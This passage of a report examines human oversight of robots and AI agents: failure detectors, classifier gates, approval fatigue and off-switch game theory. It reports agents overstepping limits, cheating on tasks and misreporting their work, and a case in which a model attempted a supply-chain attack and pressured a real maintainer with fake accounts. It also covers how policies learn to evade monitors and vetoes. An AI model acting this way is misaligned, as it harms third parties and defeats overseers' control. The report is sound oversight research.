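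The alarms are less useful when the robot rarely fails. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts at new tasks and fails half of them. At the conformal rates, the detector gives about 309 timely warnings and 186 false alarms. If the robot fails only 5% of the time, the detector gives about 31 timely warnings and 353 false alarms. Error signals from the brain had the same problem with the Baxter robot.

Results on physical robots are weaker. On new tasks with a real arm, Podolinsky and colleagues' detector scored 25.8 for early detection, where a perfect detector would score 100 and random flagging would score 20. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms in one test. On a physical robot, the best monitors caught 8 of 11 failures in a stove task and 8 of 14 in a task with cups, with one false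 alarm in each. The stove task had only eight successful attempts, so the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 50%. In the cup task, the monitor caught all six failures on the second cup but missed all four on the first, because those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

### How early the warning comes

The monitor with the 99% detection rate typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure began. In the stove task on the physical robot, a different monitor typically raised it about two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. Two seconds is enough for a person who is ready to act, since people stopped an exoskeleton with their eyes in about one second. But someone reading a book would first have to look up and work out what was wrong.

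Part of the difficulty comes from the training data. The detector in *SAFE* learned from attempts that each had a single label, so it treated every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, even the first few seconds, before anything had gone wrong. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) show examples in *FailureSpot* where the *SAFE* detector raised its alarm too early or too late, and they label individual moments instead. Podolinsky and colleagues trained only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure, so that their detector would learn what leads up to one. On the simulated tasks in the table, other ways of labeling lowered the early-detection score by 24% to 50% on average.

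Monitors that only watch the scene are less likely to give an early warning, because a mistake has to become visible before they can detect it. For example, they can easily detect a spilled cup, but only after the spill.

### Self-reported confidence and requests for help

The VLA's own confidence gave poor results because, as *CalVLA* (2026) points out, these models learn to imitate demonstrated actions, and imitation doesn't teach them whether an attempt will succeed. A robot can therefore miss its grasp and then, with high confidence, try to place an object it isn't holding. To correct this, *CalVLA* trains the model on the outcomes of its attempts, while *VLAConf* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and estimates the chance of success from its internal features.

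The raw uncertainty values can still be useful. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses a second network to trigger requests for help based on how the model's uncertainty changes over time. This worked best when people had labeled the individual steps at which help was needed.

AI agents that work on computers also overestimate themselves. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the reviewer had more information. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates.

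Review by another agent may not be enough. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read other agents' analyses and estimated how often repeating an analysis would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated at only 0.34 with the results of actual repeats. The correlation fell to 0.18 when the data contained no real effect, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

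A robot with well-calibrated confidence still has to decide what to do when it is uncertain. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a vision-language model compares several actions the policy could take. The robot then acts, asks the user a question in plain language, or requests more training if none of the actions would work. The method assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) adds that a request is worthwhile only if the person can help, so the robot also considers its recent progress, the results of earlier requests and the operator's expertise.

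Other systems let the person correct the policy without waiting for a request. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's steering commands with the actions of a pretrained VLA. *Assistron* (2026) combines spoken instructions with joystick input in a task where only the user knows how the objects should be arranged. These systems have no alarm to evaluate, because the person detects the errors. That suits a user who is already watching the arm, as most prosthesis users are.

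### Which gates are independent of the policy

An eye veto works well because the eye signal rarely fails when the decoder does. The gates for learned policies vary a lot in how often they fail at the same time as the policy.

| Gate | What it reads | What it shares with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a takeover switch | The scene | Almost nothing |
| The Blocker | The screen and the proposed action | The screen image |
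| Vision-language monitor | Camera images | The cameras, and perhaps similar training data |
| Detector on internal features | The policy's own computations | The policy's view of the scene |
| ThriftyDAgger's requests | Disagreement between networks and estimated success | Most of its training data |
| The policy's stated confidence | The policy's own output | Everything |

The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that monitors inside a robot's policy can warn before anything goes visibly wrong, but designers have to refit them for each policy, whereas external monitors work with any policy. *Foresight* (2026) falls between the two, using a separate model to predict what the policy's planned actions will lead to.

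Sharing the policy's view matters most when the policy misidentifies an object. A robot that mistakes the sugar for the salt will probably reach for the sugar smoothly, and its internal features may look much as they do in a successful attempt. In the simulated tasks that Podolinsky and colleagues used, acting on the wrong object was the most common failure, at 37%. They don't report how often their detector caught this failure in time.

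External monitors have their own weaknesses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a vision-language monitor with a check on whether the policy's successive plans agree. The consistency check caught 99% of erratic failures, and together the two caught every failure, with false alarms in 13% of successful attempts. But when the vision-language models were given only a single image, they wrongly flagged at least 93% of successes, often because they treated reaching the time limit as a failure.

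The combined monitor raises an alarm if either part does, and the detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) follows the same rule. This is the opposite of requiring several signals before a prosthesis moves. If two detectors each catch 80% of failures and give 5% false alarms, and their errors are independent, the pair catches 96% and gives almost 10% false alarms. Combining two detectors that use the same internal features would help much less, because they would tend to miss the same failures.

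Even a perfect failure detector would not replace the user's veto. The detector estimates whether the robot will complete the instruction, but a user may want to stop a robot that is correctly bringing them a drink, for example because the phone rings.

### Policies that learn to get past the gate

Almost all of these tests used policies that made mistakes but had not learned to evade detection. The robots in *SAFE* and in the tests by Podolinsky and colleagues learned their tasks without any contact with the detector, so their training did not reward them for avoiding it. A prosthesis decoder also makes many errors, but it is not rewarded when the veto misses one.

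The Road Runner policy had no concept of a Blocker, but it tried millions of actions, earned points whenever one got through, and found the one corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't work. Low error rates in the first 16 million frames did not reveal this weakness. The Pong Blocker worked even against a policy trained to seek out the forbidden zone, but its rule, which forbade getting too close to the bottom of the screen, was very simple.

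Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyzed what different learning algorithms do when a supervisor overrides their actions. Some ignore the overrides, while others learn to avoid those that reduce their reward. A developer can therefore lower the risk of such avoidance by choosing the right algorithm, though the analysis concerns what the algorithms learn in the long run.

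The choice matters because some robot training already uses interventions as a reward signal. *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier method, RLIF, which penalizes the policy whenever a person starts to take over. The policy can avoid the penalty by behaving well, but also by making its mistakes where the person can't see them. Similarly, if a policy is trained against a detector of its internal features, those features could change until the detector no longer fires, while the robot goes on making the same mistakes. A fair test of a gate that uses such a detector would reward a policy for getting past it and measure how long the gate keeps blocking the policy's mistakes.

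## How people supervise AI agents in practice

In the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a person checked every action for a few hours, and then a classifier replaced the person. Products built on AI agents are now also moving from human review to classifiers. The best-documented case is Claude Code, which by default asked the user before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though large companies still have to opt in. Most of the figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which sells the product and has an interest in showing the classifier is safe.

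### What happens to one command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, kept on the user's computer or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

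With approval prompts, the agent shows the command and waits for a yes or no. The user can also tell it to stop asking about commands of that kind, which adds a rule to an allow-list.

Auto mode, the newer default, has three tiers. The first is an allow-list, which lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any actions permitted by narrow rules the user has added. The second allows edits to files inside the project, because version control lets the user review or undo them. The third sends everything else to the classifier, including the command to delete the branches.

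The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks the action, and errs toward blocking. If it blocks, the second stage reasons at length about the same information and can let the action through. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. This makes the classifier more independent than a detector that reads a robot policy's internal features. But it is another Claude model, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the agent.

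In one system, an automated reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user agrees to it. A vague request to clean up therefore doesn't cover deleting branches on a shared server. When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, control goes back to the human.

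On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier's first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

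Agents can also go wrong because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A separate program scans this material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% of the attacks succeeded with its "Auto-review" gate and 19% in its "Full Access" mode, so the gate stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test shows much less about Anthropic's gate, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without it. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

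### Approving a plan

Users can also check the agent's plan before it starts. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which the agent drafts a list of steps that the user can edit. The interface then tracks how many steps are complete. The system's designers hypothesize that users who have agreed on a plan can watch the work less closely.

People seem to engage with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to run a single command. Some of that gap must reflect taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. Users are also more likely to have opinions about what a plan covers. Most people who ask for a new web page know whether they want a sign-up form, but few want to judge a shell command.

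But a plan can't cover what the agent does when a step fails. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A user could have approved "share the report" without imagining that. The classifier blocked the attempt to publish because it checks actions one at a time.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

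By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. So a lot of people had decided that the prompts weren't worth reading.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

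The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so people whose own files are at risk may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But that doesn't explain why the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve so many actions. It differs from automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's output, because even a user who distrusts the agent can get worn down by prompts.

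The experiment also shows that a tired reviewer adds little to a classifier. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. Those commands were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

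Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constantly asking for confirmation won't produce safe behavior, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense only if the reviewer is less tired than the testers were after 50 prompts.

### From approving to interrupting

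Anthropic's field study from February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, shows that supervision habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

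Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Part of this shift is almost inevitable, because someone who approves every command can stop the agent by saying no and rarely needs to interrupt it. The experienced users may also differ from newer users in other ways. The data on automatic approval cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the report had averaged about five sessions a day. These users were probably professionals with harder tasks, and they may have worked this way from the start.

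People mostly interrupted the agent to improve its work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing damage wasn't among the five most common reasons, though some corrections may have prevented it.

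The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops are to get approval before acting. On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

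An interruption is a veto after the movement has started, so it works only if the harm can still be prevented or undone. Of nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, the study classed 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Version control can restore only work that the user has saved to it, so the classifier now receives information about any unsaved work before it decides whether to allow a command that could discard it.

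People also supervised agents less on harder work, with some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. There is little independent evidence on these habits. The study cites a 2025 paper by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents, and a survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by people.

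### When most alarms are false

If a classifier handles routine approvals, people only have to review the actions it flags. How well this works depends heavily on how often the agent misbehaves.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes one cheat by an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

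Now take a hypothetical gate that catches 95% of the runs with cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. If *c* is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, the chance that a flag is right is

$$P(\text{cheating} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.95\,c}{0.95\,c + 0.05\,(1-c)}$$

The table shows what a reviewer would get from 1,000 runs of each model.

| Model | Cheating rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
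|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 | 50 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 39 | 48 | 45% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 76 | 46 | 62% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 484 | 25 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 597 | 19 | 97% |

The gate performs equally well in every row. But with the best-behaved model, the reviewer sees between six and seven false flags for every real one, and dismissing them all unread would be right 87% of the time. That makes it hard to stay alert. The gate still flags 95% of the cheating, but if the reviewer dismisses half of the real flags, the two together stop only 47.5% of it. Robot failure detectors have the same problem when the robot rarely fails.

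With Grok 4.7, nearly all of the more than 500 flags deserve attention, and another 25 runs with cheating go unflagged, so using a different model would be better than hiring more reviewers.

A second, more careful check can make flags worth reading. If the gate had the same rates as Anthropic's two-stage classifier, it would catch 83% of bad cases and wrongly flag 0.4% of good ones. With a cheating rate of 0.8%, it would produce about seven correct flags and four false ones per 1,000 runs. It would miss more cheating, but most of its flags would be correct. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic measured the classifier's rates on single actions, not whole runs.

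Even a low error rate per action can produce errors in many sessions. A 1% error rate made a brain switch fire every six seconds. For an agent, a 0.4% chance of a false block per action gives a session of 26 actions about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at one company included at least one refusal by the classifier, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure.

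Nobody knows the right value of *c* for a particular workplace, either. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that range, the share of the hypothetical gate's flags that are correct rises from 19% to 62%. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. If the gate detected misreporting as well as it detects cheating, about 28% of its flags would be correct.

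The rate can also change while the agents are working. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At those rates, 94% of the hypothetical gate's flags would be right for the first group and 28% for the second. Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading, since most agents copied one even when it was labeled "rejected". A gate that blocks bad work but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore end up with more bad work to block.

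### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An ordinary programming assistant usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The oversight needed depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a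 match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Bringing an agent to a "safe state" can require more than halting it. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, so the developer has to work out in advance what the agent should do if stopped at each stage.

The article is weaker on automation bias. It requires that people be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, but awareness may not help much against the 50th prompt of the day. It also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch. A company could have a stop button, a trained supervisor and a written warning about over-reliance, and still let most dangerous actions through. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses how to check whether a system meets these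 oversight requirements.

Anthropic argues against laws that would make people approve every action an agent takes, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells autonomous agents and so has a commercial interest in this position, but the tester experiment supports it. Article 14 doesn't require such approvals for most systems, and it allows a supervisor to watch and intervene instead.

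None of this applies yet. Many of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance as reasons the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

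### What usage logs can't show

A log records that a user clicked "approve", but not whether they read the command. The time before the click doesn't establish this either, because two seconds is enough to read a familiar command, and a user who takes two minutes may have been away from the screen.

The lack of data on mistakes that nobody noticed is an even bigger gap. If two people each interrupt 9% of turns, but the agent needed correcting in 10% of the first person's turns and 30% of the second's, the first is supervising well and the second is missing most of the problems. The rise from 5% to 9% therefore can't show whether experienced users catch a larger share of errors.

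Anthropic could only estimate how often a person was involved in an agent's actions. It had its model Claude judge this from the context of each action, and 73% of actions appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the real figure is probably lower. But a customer may review the agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see.

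Comparisons between groups of users have a similar weakness. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The classifier may not explain this difference, because users chose their own mode. They may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise that mode's rate of harm however carefully they read the prompts.

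Users may also be approving a false account of the work. Transluce, which conducted the 8,600-session study, examined one session in which an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, includes five cases in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents in the collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case, including those five.

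Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires knowing the right answer in advance. The tester experiment could measure this because the researchers had planted the dangerous command themselves. An employer could also plant fake requests among real approval prompts, making them look dangerous but harmless if approved, and count how many its staff refuse.

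## Where the comparison between prosthesis users and AI overseers holds and fails

The case for borrowing from prosthetics is an argument by analogy. A prosthesis and an AI agent both act on an imperfect reading of what a person wants, and both need a check before a proposed action takes effect. If dwell rules and vetoes make an unreliable prosthesis safer, similar checks should make an agent safer.

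An eye veto works on a robotic hand only because the eye signal rarely fails when the decoder does, the hand closes slowly, the wearer can see it, an open or still hand does little harm, and the wearer is deciding about their own body. Someone overseeing an AI agent may have none of these advantages.

### Who has proposed the transfer

Few researchers have applied designs from assistive robots to the oversight of AI agents. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct proposal. Its example is a personal AI assistant with access to someone's calendar and email. The assistant can probably move a routine appointment by itself, but it should ask before canceling an important meeting.

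Research on shared autonomy already has rules for such choices, which weigh the quality of the machine's decision against the delay and disruption of handing control to a person. Mirsky and colleagues suggest using these rules to decide when an agent acts, asks a question, seeks permission or returns control. The rules would also have to account for whether an action can be undone and whether the person is available. The proposal is an untested direction for research, and it draws on shared autonomy in general rather than on BCIs.

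Other researchers have borrowed individual parts of neuroprosthetic control. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses the brain's error signals as a reward for training a robot, and *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) uses EEG signs of satisfaction to steer a language model's answers. These signals shape what the machine does next, but they don't let the person block an action before it happens. Burns's *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety* explores using BCIs to oversee AI and intervene faster. That would help only if sending the stop signal is what takes the time, and often the delay comes from working out what the agent has done.

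### Random errors and chosen ones

When a decoder misreads a resting brain and closes the hand, the movement is an accident, but an AI agent's harmful action can be a step in a plan. This happened in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It went outside the network and attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the target might install. It submitted the code to a real person's project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

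According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The test was run with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off, so this rate does not show how often Mythos 5 would take such actions in ordinary use.

During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise to the summary of the model's earlier work, just before it submitted the malicious code. With all 16 statements, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs.

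After about four statements, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person, but the information did not change its actions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" cut the attacks to 3 in 25. This plain prohibition worked much better than the facts did, and it might have worked better still if it had come from the user as an instruction rather than appearing as a note in a summary.

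The model's mistakes were also biased. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would have supported both conclusions. For example, 90% of Mythos 5's answers treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a staged target, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers knew the maintainer was real, so they may have found it easier to spot bad arguments for the wrong answer. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but their evidence for this is indirect.

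Dwell works best against brief errors. If an agent makes the same biased inference three times in a row, the agreement is very little evidence that the inference is correct. Decoder drift also causes lasting errors, which prosthesis designers handle by recalibrating or adding a separate stop signal. A separate signal can also stop a biased agent.

However, an AI agent may look for a way around a stop signal, which a decoder never does. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Judging by its reasoning, the main reason it didn't in the other runs was a practical barrier, such as failing to get an email account. If an overseer blocks one route, such an agent may therefore just try another.

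Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never attempted delivery in these challenges. But the newer Anthropic models recognized much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the improvement may be smaller in real use. A prosthesis decoder can also do worse at home than in the laboratory, but for reasons other than recognizing a test.

### Why a machine might accept a veto

A decoder can't resist a veto, because the stop signal overrides whatever it outputs, but an agent that can change its own surroundings might be able to disable the veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

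In their game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about what that is. Suppose an agent could delete a folder. There is a 70% chance that the user wants it gone, in which case deleting it scores 10 points, and a 30% chance that the user still needs it, in which case deleting it scores −10. Doing nothing scores 0.

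Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. If the agent waits and the user always decides correctly, the good deletions go ahead and the bad ones don't, for an average of 7. The agent therefore gains 3 points by allowing the veto. The gain shrinks if the user sometimes gives the wrong answer:

| How often the user errs | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
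| 0% | 7 | 3 |
| 10% | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 |
| 30% | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 3 | −1 |

If *c* is the chance that the action is right and *e* is the chance that the user errs, then with these payoffs

$$\text{gain} = 10\,(1 - c - e)$$

So waiting helps only if the user errs less often than the agent would. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the user must be wrong less than 5% of the time. False vetoes caused the same problem for accurate robots.

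Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. For imperfect people, they set the probability of allowing an action worth *U* at

$$P(\text{allow}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 5, people misjudge an action worth 10 or −10 about 12% of the time and one worth 1 or −1 about 45% of the time. The formula assumes that people are careful when a lot is at stake. The software testers who suffered from approval fatigue don't fit it well, because they let most of the clearly dangerous commands through.

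The paper's example of an unreliable person is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch. According to the paper, the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. That is true of the adult's judgment, but an error has the same effect on the calculation whether the person decides wrongly or the device misreads the decision. A decoder that gets 30% of answers wrong makes the veto in the folder example worthless even if its user never errs. The prosthesis user then needs a better signal rather than the better information an AI overseer usually needs.

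One objection is that a real agent may not resemble the machine in the game. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not value learning what people want, or might not be certain that a person's response would reveal it. The AISI experiment is discouraging here because the game requires an agent whose actions respond to evidence about people's interests.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that treats its goal as settled. In the folder example, this means setting *c* to 1, so the gain is never positive and the veto can only hinder the agent. Such an agent could avoid being vetoed without disabling the switch, by making itself indispensable or influencing people so that they never use the veto. Clark argues that even a goal of promoting human welfare doesn't rule this out, but accepts that the prevalence of such agents is disputed and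 that an agent truly unsure of its goal can prefer to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that follows orders literally. But that advantage can disappear if the robot has the wrong model of what people care about, and Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

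A designer can also avoid relying on the agent's motives by using a permission system that the agent can't bypass. This works without the agent's cooperation, just as an emergency stop works regardless of the decoder's output. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), by contrast, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person can't override it if it acts, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask. The off-switch game matters most where the permission system isn't fully separate from the agent.

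### Time to react

People could stop a closing exoskeleton in about a second, but an agent can delete a folder faster than that.

On the other hand, an AI overseer can have much more time to judge a single action than a prosthesis user, who must correct a tipping cup before it spills. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that pause before consequential actions, hold finished work for review, or stop only at risky steps such as irreversible ones.

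The number of actions makes oversight difficult. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents produce steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. If an agent acts every 10 seconds and each review takes 30, checking everything would take three hours for each hour of the agent's work. Holding only 2% of actions for review would cut this to under four minutes, but someone overseeing 50 such agents would again need three hours.

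Waiting also leaves the user worse off, and the off-switch game omits this loss. In the folder example, a delay that lost the user 3 points would cancel the whole benefit of a perfect veto.

In the AISI incident, staff took much longer to notice the agents' activity than to stop it. Willison quotes the technical report as dating the activity from 25 to 28 July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff noticed unusual data transfers on the 28th and contained the incident within about an hour. A faster stop button would have shortened the incident by at most that hour, but it could have ended days earlier if somebody had been watching from the start.

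### Seeing what the machine is doing

A prosthesis user needs no expertise to see that the arm is heading for the wrong cup, but an AI overseer may read a command correctly and still not know what it will do to a system that other people built. Mitchell and colleagues add that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice.

AI agents have also been linked to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. A programmer who stops writing code may get worse at judging it, but a prosthesis user still knows which cup they want even if a robot usually fetches it.

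Software has one advantage because it can leave a complete record of its commands for other programs to check. A user watching a robotic arm can't see what its policy will do next.

But a record can be misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

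Limited visibility can also weaken a cooperative machine's reason to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the user knows which version of an operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows which version its file-deleting code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

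| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 point on average. If the agent runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits only with the other kind, the average is 1.75 points. So even when the user is perfectly rational and the agent wants only what the user wants, both do best if the agent sometimes acts without giving the user a chance to veto.

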